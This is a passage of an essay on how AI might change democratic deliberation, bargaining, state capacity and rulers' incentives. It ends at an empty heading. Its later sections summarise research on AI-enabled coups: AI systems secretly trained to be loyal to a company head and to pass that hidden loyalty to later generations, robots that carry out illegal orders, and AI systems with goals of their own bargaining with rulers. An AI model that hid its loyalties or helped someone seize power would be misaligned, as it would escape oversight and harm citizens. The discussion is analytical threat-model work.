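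People may also endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement helps them prepare for a decision, but a parliament setting the retirement age still has to choose a specific age.

### Larger groups and absent citizens

Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a system seeking the approval of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in clusters of ten tables, and finally combining the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level to see where their view had dropped out. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real dispute.

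Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *Habermolt* and let AI agents deliberate for absent people, much like the delegates Hall proposes. On their public platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins debates by itself, writing opinions and ranking possible group statements.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. When agents worked from their notes alone, opinions in the same debate had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the closest possible match. The average was 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. The platform relies on users to catch mistakes, but only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion.

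The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model that was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements are less representative, but their evidence for this is mixed. One judge predicted that the agents would prefer the specific statement to a standard one 26 per cent of the time, while the other predicted 87 per cent. Asking the users themselves would be a better test.

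Another way to avoid vagueness is to produce several statements instead of one. In generative social choice, which the computer scientist Sara Fish and her co-authors proposed in 2023, a language model helps to write a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. Suppose ten statements represent 1,000 people. The method guarantees that no group of 100 or more would all rate the same missing statement at least, say, 4 out of 5 while all rating their own assigned statement below 4. A united tenth of the participants therefore can't be left out. The proof assumes that the model can predict people's ratings and find the best statement for any group, which real models do only approximately. A parliament could use such a list to learn what the public thinks, but it would still have to choose among the views on it.

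Some critics think these tools have the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted to steer discussion towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that most platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". Reber's criticism partly applies to the Habermas Machine, since its participants never talk to each other. But they do respond to a shared text and see it change, which ordinary surveys don't allow.

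People who distrust AI may also refuse to take part. Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, and sceptics about AI were especially reluctant. An assembly without sceptics would poorly represent public opinion, above all on how to regulate AI.

### Helping losers accept a decision

When no compromise is available, somebody has to lose, and a democracy depends on the losers accepting the result. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on losers' consent in which 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour.

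An AI system first interviewed some participants for 45 minutes. Others explored an interactive map that showed other people's positions and played recordings of them describing their experiences. The rest did both or neither. Everyone then learned that the simulated decision had gone against them.

People who saw the map said they understood the decision better (by 0.77 standard deviations) and trusted it more (by 0.71), which are large effects. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that increase is weaker. Support for the policies themselves didn't measurably change, so people became more willing to accept decisions they opposed without coming to agree with them. The interview made people feel more heard, but it may also have raised their expectations. Among people who had been interviewed, the map increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations.

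The comparison group saw little more than the result and a brief justification, so almost any fuller explanation might have helped. More troublingly, the researchers filled each map mostly with profiles that disagreed with the viewer, to make sure everyone lost. Participants therefore came to trust a picture of public opinion that the researchers had skewed against them. A government could use the same technique to make a rigged decision feel fair.

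### Bargaining through AI agents

Bargaining reflects how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by themselves if bargaining were cheap and easy. But bargaining usually has high transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier proposes that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their circumstances and preferences. If a child on your street has asthma, the residents' agents quote a high price to diesel lorries. A delivery company's agent then works out whether to pay the residents or send the lorry another way. A neighbour on her way to hospital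 passes free. For some community decisions, the agents would vote with equal weight instead of bidding.

In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, Obadia (2026) also argues that AI will lower transaction costs. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists expect AI agents to cut these costs dramatically in digital markets.

Suppose that emitting smoke is worth $100,000 a year to a factory and harms each of 1,000 residents by $200 a year. The total harm is $200,000 a year, so stopping the smoke would bring a net gain of $100,000. If the factory has the right to emit, the residents could offer it $150,000 a year to stop, or $150 each. Before bargaining costs, the factory would be $50,000 a year better off and each resident would be $50 a year better off.

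| Bargaining cost per resident | Total bargaining cost | Net gain from stopping the smoke | Gain left after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 100 | −200 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

If bargaining costs 0.3 per resident, it would use up more than the deal is worth, so the smoke continues. At 0.01, almost the whole gain is left to share. AI agents could make the deal worthwhile without making bargaining free, since the cost only has to fall below 0.1 per resident.

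### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

In this example, each resident would do even better by letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. Someone who refuses saves 0.15, and the other 999 residents still offer 149.85, well above the 100 needed to stop the smoke. A loyal agent would therefore understate how much its owner minds the smoke. If most agents did so, the total offer would fall below 100 and the factory would keep emitting, even though bargaining cost almost nothing.

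Holdouts are a problem when a deal needs everyone's consent. Suppose now that the smoke is worth 300 to the factory, and that each resident has a right to clean air. The factory could pay every resident 0.25, which more than covers the harm, and still gain 50. But any resident can refuse, and if one demands 60 for her signature, the deal fails for everybody.

Krier anticipates that some people will hold out for more money. In his example, a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, and the homeowners form a club. Each privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one joint offer. Krier argues that homeowners wouldn't benefit from exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and too high a demand would prevent the deal. But if every homeowner has to consent, the price must satisfy whoever demands the most, and that person can still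 raise it by exaggerating.

He also suggests taxing people on the value they claim, so a homeowner who names ten million dollars would pay tax on that amount. This would discourage false claims, but it needs a government that can tax people who never agreed to the scheme. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a more general limit: when people's valuations are private and anyone may refuse, the chance of a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows, whatever procedure it uses.

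Agents also have to bargain with their owners' money. If the residents are poor and can spare only 0.05 each, they can raise just 50, and the factory will go on doing 200 worth of harm. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He suggests public vouchers for agents, similar to public defenders. Vouchers would give everyone a competent negotiator, but a rich person's negotiator would still have more money to offer.

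Someone also has to decide who holds which rights before the bargaining starts. If the residents in the original example had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 200 for permission to emit smoke, which is worth only 100 to it, so it would stop without any payment. The air ends up clean either way, but the residents are 150 better off if they hold the right, so both sides would fight hard over who gets it.

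Krier regards these starting rights as a constitutional choice for democratic politics, which brings back the problem of cycles. Suppose three groups, A, B and C, divide 100 by majority vote:

| Proposal | A gets | B gets | C gets | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 45 | 55 | B and C |
| First again | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |

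Faster agents would only repeat this cycle more quickly, so something else has to end it, such as a deadline, a constitution that protects certain rights, or a shared sense of fairness.

Krier accepts that the state has to enforce contracts, and that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen. (Promises that no court can enforce, including those of rulers, belong to the next section.)

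### What small trials can show

Hall gave a group of AI agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Free Systems reports that their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, but that they achieved almost nothing of substance. One plausible reason is that adding a clause takes an agent hardly any effort, whereas human delegates get tired and want to go home. Hall considers this a solvable design problem, and a word limit might at least keep the constitution short. Still, his experiment gives good reason to doubt that making negotiation easier is enough to produce decisions.

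The choice of model can also matter a great deal. Fortune (2026) describes simulated societies created by the company Emergence. The society run on Claude became a largely stable democracy with no crime, while the one run on Grok went extinct within four days, after 183 crimes. A trial with one model is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general.

Trials with people are more informative. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes one from June 2026, when the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in California, gave participants personal AI agents. According to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, the agents were meant to introduce people with common interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. A trial like this can show which tasks people trust an agent with. But the villagers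 chose to come, many of them worked in science or technology, and anyone who disliked a decision could go home, which is easier than leaving a country over its tax law.

National politics also gives people stronger reasons to cheat. The Habermas Machine relies on participants to state their views honestly, and volunteers in an experiment have little reason not to. If billions of dollars depended on the result, parties and companies would study the system and coach their supporters on what to write. Tessler and colleagues raised this danger in 2026 and left open whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real.

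Failures in small trials are therefore more informative than successes. Agents that write near-identical opinions for a few dozen users are unlikely to represent 50 million people faithfully. But when five strangers agree on a paragraph about childcare, that is only weak evidence that rival parties would agree on a budget.

A small deliberation can still influence a whole country if other institutions take the final decision. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 ordinary members were chosen at random, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposal, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change. An AI mediator could help such an assembly deliberate without replacing the parliamentary review or the public vote. A town council could test this by asking an AI-mediated assembly to draft part of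 the town's real budget, putting the draft to a public vote, and checking a year later whether the losing side still accepted the result.

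## Is a lack of intelligence what holds institutions back?

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks AI enthusiasts underestimate the work of carrying out a political decision. In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he describes hearing an engineer from a leading AI company predict that advanced AI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good city water system looks like.

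### A water system blocked by its losers

In Fukuyama's account, the city doesn't go ahead because so many people would lose from the project. Households don't want higher bills. Unionised water workers fear that automation will take their jobs, and business owners don't want the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who gets in their way. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

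He similarly says that intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on economic growth. A binding constraint is the shortage that limits the result, however plentiful everything else is. If a city has enough engineers for ten projects but political support for only one, hiring more engineers won't get a second one built.

Fukuyama returned to the subject in March 2026 in *What AI Hypists Miss* (quoted in Memex's *Friday 27 March, 2026*). According to Orange Pill Wiki's *The Three Circles of Policy*, a partly machine-written reference page, the essay divides policy into three circles: identifying a problem, finding the best solution and implementing it. The page quotes him as writing that "Intelligence only gets you to the end of the second circle", partly because a language model can't message the people involved or come up with resources.

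The remark about messages is out of date, because AI agents can already write to a trade union and negotiate with it. But an agent still has to offer the union something it wants, and the city may not have anything like that to offer.

Fukuyama also doesn't measure how often ignorance is the obstacle. Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini tested this in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) by telling some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, so ignorance had been holding back about one town in ten. Reminder letters are an easy case, because they cost little, raise money and threaten nobody's job.

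Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, fixed its water system, which took both knowledge and power. In 1993 the city's water authority lost 72 per cent of its water to leaks and theft and collected less than half of what it billed. By about 2009 it supplied most of the city around the clock and lost about 6 per cent. In *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (2010), Biswas and Tortajada credit good management under its director, Ek Sonn Chan. His staff surveyed the city and found thousands of connections missing from the authority's records, a job that AI could make much cheaper. But he also had to replace corrupt staff and make powerful people pay. By his own account, a general pointed a gun at him in a dispute over a water meter. He succeeded because the government backed him and foreign donors paid for new pipes.

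### Why a ruler refuses a good deal

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2003) rejects the idea that a society will bargain its way to efficient policies whoever holds power, and that power affects only how people share the gains. The reasoning behind this idea is that if a reform creates large gains, the winners could in principle pay the losers to accept it. Coase made a similar argument about polluters and their neighbours.

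Acemoglu distinguishes two reasons a country might have bad policies. Its leaders may be mistaken about what works, in which case a good AI adviser could help. Or they may know that a policy is bad for the country and choose it because it is good for them. He thinks this conflict of interests matters more, and that bargaining doesn't remove it because nobody outside the state can hold the powerful to their promises.

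Suppose a country produces 50 units of output a year. The ruler takes 10 and the citizens keep 40. A reform would double output to 100 but end the ruler's power to take any of it. The citizens promise to pay him 20 a year in compensation.

| Outcome | Ruler gets | Citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 10 | 40 |
| Reform, and the citizens keep their promise | 20 | 80 |
| Reform, and the citizens break their promise | 0 | 100 |

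Everyone would be better off with the reform and the compensation than without the reform. But once the ruler has lost power, the courts answer to the new government, so he can't make anyone pay him, and the citizens gain 20 by keeping the money. The ruler expects to end up with nothing, so he blocks the reform and the country forgoes 50 a year.

Perfect knowledge doesn't help, because an adviser who could see the future would tell the ruler that the citizens won't pay. Better knowledge could even prevent a reform. If the ruler thinks the chance of payment is *p*, he expects to receive 20*p* and accepts only if *p* is above one half. A trusting ruler who put the chance at 60 per cent would agree to the reform. If an accurate adviser then convinced him that it was 10 per cent, he would refuse unless the citizens promised him more than the country's whole output of 100.

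Paying the ruler in advance turns the problem round, since he could take the money and stay in power.

Rulers have good reason to distrust such promises. When India became independent, hundreds of princes gave up their states in return for yearly payments called privy purses, which the constitution guaranteed. In 1970 the government tried to end the payments by withdrawing its recognition of the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then won a large majority, and in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the purses. Many Indians thought it absurd for a poor democracy to pay former princes, and they may have been right. But any ruler considering a similar bargain could see that even a constitutional guarantee had lasted only about two decades.

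When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it promised slave owners 20 million pounds. The owners and their allies still had influence in Parliament, and the government did pay them soon after abolition. The enslaved people received nothing. Buying off the people who block a reform can therefore be deeply unjust. Buying off a city's water mafias would be unjust in the same way, though less so.

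### Could AI make promises enforceable?

AI could help people keep agreements by making cheating easier to detect. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and inspected each other's sites. AI that analysed satellite images and sensor readings could make such checks cheaper and extend them to equipment that is harder to find. Such AI might have eased part of the dispute over the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy.

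Detection works well between two armed states because each can rearm if it catches the other cheating. A ruler who has given up his army can't respond this way. The Indian princes knew that their payments had stopped, but they no longer had armies with which to respond.

The citizens could also automate the agreement by putting money in a foreign account, with software that released it to the ruler once he left office and returned it to them if he stayed. Neither side would have to trust the other. But if the ruler expected to take 10 a year for another ten years, the account would have to hold more than 100, or two and a half times the citizens' yearly income. They would probably have to borrow most of it, and the lenders would have to trust them to repay it.

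People can also override software. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by automatic contracts on the Ethereum network, and took about $50 million in Ethereum's currency. Ethereum's developers and most of its users changed the network's software to reverse the theft. They had a good reason, but a government that controlled the computers or the money could also override software to avoid a payment it no longer wanted to make.

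An automated treaty would be binding only if nobody could override the system that enforced it. But that system would also enforce foolish promises, which would make it harder for later governments to correct mistakes. Automated enforcement is therefore most promising for limited deals in which both sides can put up something valuable in advance, such as a deposit that a company loses if it breaks a safety rule.

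### AI as a social technology

Institutions would have problems even if every promise were enforceable, because nobody who runs a large organisation can know everything that happens in it. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also make a complicated world manageable by leaving out most of the detail. A price reduces everything that went into making a product to one number, and a census sorts millions of people into a few categories. A language model is a compressed summary of an enormous amount of text.

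Simplifying makes large-scale cooperation possible, but it also creates winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain what was wrong with such a technical system. Farrell and Shalizi expect that people harmed by an AI system may have the same difficulty.

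They think AI will solve some administrative problems. The branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense has a programme to agree on terms, and language models are very good at translating between these vocabularies. Models can also connect records scattered across many offices. But two branches sometimes use different words because they do things differently, and a smooth translation could hide that difference until a joint operation went wrong.

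AI may do less to help leaders discover what their subordinates are hiding. China's central government has judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, giving them a reason to falsify the figures. If leaders rely on AI reports instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to tailor the documents that the AI reads. False reports contributed to the famine in Maoist China, where provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

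There is also a limit to what any calculation can settle. Suppose the city has these three plans for its water system:

| Plan | Rise in bills | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 300 |
| B | 20% | 0 |
| C | 25% | 100 |

AI could show that C is worse than B on both counts, and perhaps find a better plan that nobody had thought of. But choosing between A and B means deciding how to weigh higher bills against lost jobs. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht as saying "you can't optimize a trade-off", and point out that officials at every level face such choices.

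One alternative is to look for plans that do acceptably well under many different goals and forecasts. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019) suggests building AI systems that work this way, though it describes the idea as hopeful speculation. This approach could make compromise easier because it doesn't require settling on a single view of the public good. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as acceptable, and a worker about to lose her job may disagree with that decision.

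Farrell and Shalizi's argument about trade-offs is stronger than their argument that AI handles unusual cases badly. They argue that statistical models do well on average by doing worse in rare situations, and cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who warned in 2024 that automated analysis of public comments tends to miss new and unexpected ideas. But models have improved a great deal since then. A ministry could measure the weakness by adding a few unusual but valuable comments to a consultation and counting how many the system reported.

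### What governments have measured

The British government has tested an AI tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes that officials then check. In a Scottish trial in 2025, the tool analysed more than 2,000 responses about the regulation of cosmetic procedures. Its agreement with human reviewers scored about 0.76, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the government said the differences had little effect on which themes were most common. That is reassuring about common opinions, but it is weak evidence on whether the tool would miss an important comment from one person.

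Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The government said the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government decided to abolish the water regulator, which required new legislation. AI can greatly reduce the time spent reading public comments, but reading them is a small part of reforming an industry.

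The government estimates that Consult could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations, but estimates of time saved can be misleading. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 20,000 British civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Users in the Department for Business and Trade's own Copilot trial also reported saving time, but the department found no robust evidence that they had become more productive.

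AI could also expose waste, if officials give it enough information and check its findings. In 2025 ProPublica reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used AI to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued roughly 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Tech Policy Press' *Using AI to Reform Government Is Much Harder Than It Looks* notes that enthusiasm for such reform extends well beyond DOGE, including to states led by Democrats.

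Finding waste can reduce it when officials expect consequences. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. If AI made audits cheap enough to cover every project, the gain could be large. But officials also responded by giving more project jobs to their relatives, a practice that auditors were less likely to punish.

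In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement and promised that public tenders would be free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a person.

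In December 2025 the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest because prosecutors suspected her of rigging tenders. The allegations don't show that Diella favoured anybody, but they do illustrate a weakness in the plan, since officials who might want to rig a tender can also control the software, the data or the conditions that bidders have to meet. Judging whether an AI minister made procurement fairer would require comparing prices and bidders before and after its appointment.

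A government also needs some state capacity before AI can add much. The Niskanen Center's *AI in Government* argues that the benefits depend far more on governance, incentives and organisational capacity than on the particular tools. The Center for Global Development warns that public services in poorer countries may fall behind unless financing, infrastructure and the capacity to implement AI grow quickly. A city that can't maintain its water pipes may also struggle to maintain the sensors and records an AI system would need.

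### When procedure is the obstacle

Sometimes nobody powerful objects to a project, but officials still can't complete it because of their own rules. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, describes an example in *Recoding America* (2023). During the pandemic she helped lead a team that examined California's backlog of unemployment claims. One claims processor kept calling himself "the new guy", although he had worked there for 17 years. The rules were so complicated that the real experts had been there 25 years or more. The agency hired thousands of people to clear the backlog, but they couldn't handle the difficult claims, and training them took up the experts' time.

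AI could help here by giving a new employee quick access to what the experts know. It could also help simplify the rules. In San Francisco, the city attorney's office and researchers at Stanford used AI to search the city's laws for every report that officials had to write. They found about 500, including one on newspaper stands that no longer existed. After consulting the departments, the city attorney proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. The city's elected supervisors still had to approve the changes.

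Pahlka argues that rules grow more rigid as they pass down through an organisation. A law states a general aim, a department turns it into detailed guidance, and a contractor treats the guidance as a fixed requirement. One of her examples is a ground system for GPS satellites, which included a needless piece of software that made the system slower and more complicated. Everyone thought a 1996 law required the software, but the law did not mention software of that kind. The requirement came from layers of guidance that officials had built on the law. An AI system could trace such a requirement to its source in minutes, but an official would still need the authority to ignore it, and might rather follow a pointless rule than risk blame for breaking it.

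Fukuyama also thinks that excessive procedure holds back American government. Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, interviewed him in October 2026 and reports in *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* that Fukuyama thinks the years after Trump may bring civil service and permitting reforms that were previously out of reach. This is more hopeful than his water example, but it depends on a change in politics.

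Many procedures also protect people from careless or abusive officials, and AI can make it easier to use those procedures to delay decisions. In 2025 the British company Objector began offering AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. This helps residents who can't afford a lawyer, but planners may have to answer many more objections. If planners use AI to write the replies, both sides could write far more without planners reaching a decision any sooner.

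### Which obstacles would yield

Fukuyama's imaginary city has several kinds of obstacle, and AI would affect them differently.

| Obstacle | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows where the water goes | Compare bills, meter readings and sensor data | The cost of repairs |
| Businesses fear roadworks | Plan shorter closures | Some disruption |
| Households fear higher bills | Reduce leaks and design costs | Some people who pay more than they gain |
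| Workers fear for their jobs | Work out fair compensation | Doubt that the city will pay it |
| The finance minister has other priorities | Estimate the benefits more accurately | A choice between water and, say, schools |
| Armed gangs sell water | Find illegal connections | The need for police who will confront them |

Intelligence most easily reduces ignorance and high administrative costs. It can only partly resolve conflicts of interest, by making projects cheaper, which leaves more money to compensate the losers. Intelligence alone does little against distrust or force, and it can't determine whose interests should count for more.

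Fukuyama is therefore right that a better design wouldn't be enough, but he goes too far in saying that a superintelligent machine couldn't overcome the obstacles. The city could first use AI to find leaks and unpaid bills, which would raise money without much new construction. It could then compensate the water workers before automating any jobs, so they wouldn't have to rely on a promise.

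## Would rulers still have reason to govern well?

Rulers who care little about the public often serve it anyway, because they need its work, taxes, soldiers or votes. If AI did the work and the fighting, a ruler could have excellent advice but little reason to use it for anyone else's benefit. Two theories of political power help show what might change.

### Why an elite would share power

Fear of revolution helped persuade Britain's political elite to give more people the vote in 1832. But a frightened elite can give up less by paying people off until the danger passes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why this sometimes fails.

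Their model has two players, a rich elite that governs and a poorer majority. In each period, both learn whether conditions favour a revolt. The elite then either gives everyone the vote or keeps power and decides how much to tax itself and pay the poor. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they revolt in favourable conditions, the elite loses everything, but the revolt also destroys part of the country's wealth. If the poor get the vote, they set the tax as high as they can without driving people to move their work out of the taxed economy.

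An elite that keeps power has no reason to go on paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Suppose a poor citizen's yearly income is *w* without payments, *d* with the largest possible payments and *r* after a revolution. Let *q* be the chance in any year that conditions favour a revolt, and β the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. Without the vote, the poor revolt if

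$$r > d - \beta(1-q)(d-w)$$

The right-hand side is the average yearly value of living under an elite that pays as much as it can, but only when it is frightened. With invented incomes of *w* = 10, *d* = 16 and *r* = 14, and β = 0.95, the choices look like this:

| What the poor expect | Average yearly value |
|---|---|
| Payments when they could revolt, one year in 20 | 10.6 |
| Payments when they could revolt, four years in five | 14.9 |
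| A revolution | 14 |
| The vote | 16 |

If a chance to revolt comes only once in 20 years, the poor won't settle for payments that will stop once the chance passes. The elite has to give them the vote, which lets them tax the rich even in years when they can't revolt. If the chance comes in four years out of five, payments are enough, because the elite will nearly always be frightened enough to make them. An opposition organised well enough to threaten revolt often can therefore make democracy less likely.

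Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while its monarch and landowners kept most of the power. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote. A handful of countries is too few to confirm this explanation, and they accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the paper, so its reasoning is more reliable than the exact boundary it draws between the two outcomes.

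In the model, an elite can't take the vote back, but real elites sometimes do. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, mention many military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically at reducing redistribution.

### Why a ruler would pay for clean water

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, assumes that a ruler wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power.

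Suppose a country of ten million people has a budget of 100 million. The ruler can give the money to supporters or spend it on a water system worth 30 to each resident. The water system is worth 300 million in total, three times its cost.

| | Ten supporters | Five million supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for each supporter | 10 million | 20 |
| Value of clean water to each supporter | 30 | 30 |
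| What keeps them loyal | Cash | Clean water |

The ruler's character is the same in both columns. With these figures, water becomes the better way to keep power once the coalition exceeds about 3.3 million people.

A small coalition is even cheaper to keep if its members are easy to replace. Suppose the ten supporters come from a selectorate of 1,000 officers, any of whom a rival might choose instead. An officer who defects has about a 1 per cent chance of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival would pay each member 10 million, defecting is worth only about 100,000 on average. The ruler can pay each supporter slightly more than that and keep almost 99 million.

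Large coalitions don't guarantee good government. Democratic politicians also hand out favours, such as subsidies to farmers in marginal districts, and a majority can neglect everyone outside it. The theory explains why a ruler would take many people's interests into account, but not why he would foresee a pandemic or admit a mistake.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any coup or robot uprising. Companies and government offices would replace people with AI one job at a time, because AI was cheaper or better. Each replacement might be sensible, but people would lose influence along with their jobs. Workers who aren't needed can't usefully strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less to fear from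 citizens who withhold their labour, and so less reason to represent them. The companies earning those profits can spend them on influencing policy and public opinion, which helps them earn more.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme case. Owners, skilled workers and labourers have always depended on one another, which gave elites a selfish reason to support reforms such as public education. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms and none to pay for a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

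The democratisation model shows a similar danger. Suppose automated surveillance and policing made revolution so difficult that its value to the poor fell from 14 to 10.5. Payments once in 20 years, worth 10.6 to the poor, would then be enough to prevent a revolution. If the value of revolution fell below 10, the elite wouldn't have to pay anything.

Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might strengthen citizens as well. If Bostrom is right that weapons of mass destruction could become cheap, rulers would have more to fear from ordinary people. AI systems might also have goals of their own, in which case a ruler would have to bargain with the systems meant to protect him. Both are possible, but neither is a comforting basis for good government. Citizens with such weapons could also threaten each other, and AI systems that bargain with a ruler may not do so on behalf of people.

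*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. People might interrupt that progress. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Chris Dorrell describes how striking American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scripts. They succeeded because their employers still needed them. Similar strikes would be much weaker once AI could do the work.

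### Armies and offices without people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more concerned about people who seize power on purpose. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. Any of these people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. After South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, the country's Constitutional Court found that the half-hearted response of soldiers and police, and protests by citizens, helped the National Assembly vote against him in time.

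Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of state could openly demand systems that obey him above all. Someone could secretly build systems that hide their true loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's computer systems.

An open demand for loyalty could look ordinary. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a military rival hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The president insists that the robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to obey both the president and the law, without deciding which comes first. The robots would then sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

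The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and the army could eventually buy a system with this loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think it would be very difficult to do this to a leading model today without anyone noticing, because many people would have to take part. It would become easier if AI replaced most of the company's researchers.

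All of this requires AI better than the best human experts at the tasks that matter for seizing power, and the military routes also require robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup if they could.

Automation could also make a coup harder. Human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, but designers could try to build robots that always refuse illegal ones. Someone would still have to decide what a robot should do when the president and the supreme court disagree about what is legal. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that nobody be able to direct enough military systems to stage a coup. The limit on how many systems anyone can direct would have to be low, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to look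 for hidden loyalties, and legislatures to develop the technical expertise to oversee the leading AI projects.

They believe such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work began immediately. A determined leader might remove some of the measures, but that would at least warn other people. The proposals also have a political advantage, because while nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems, even ambitious leaders have a reason to want limits on whoever does.

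### How such a regime could last

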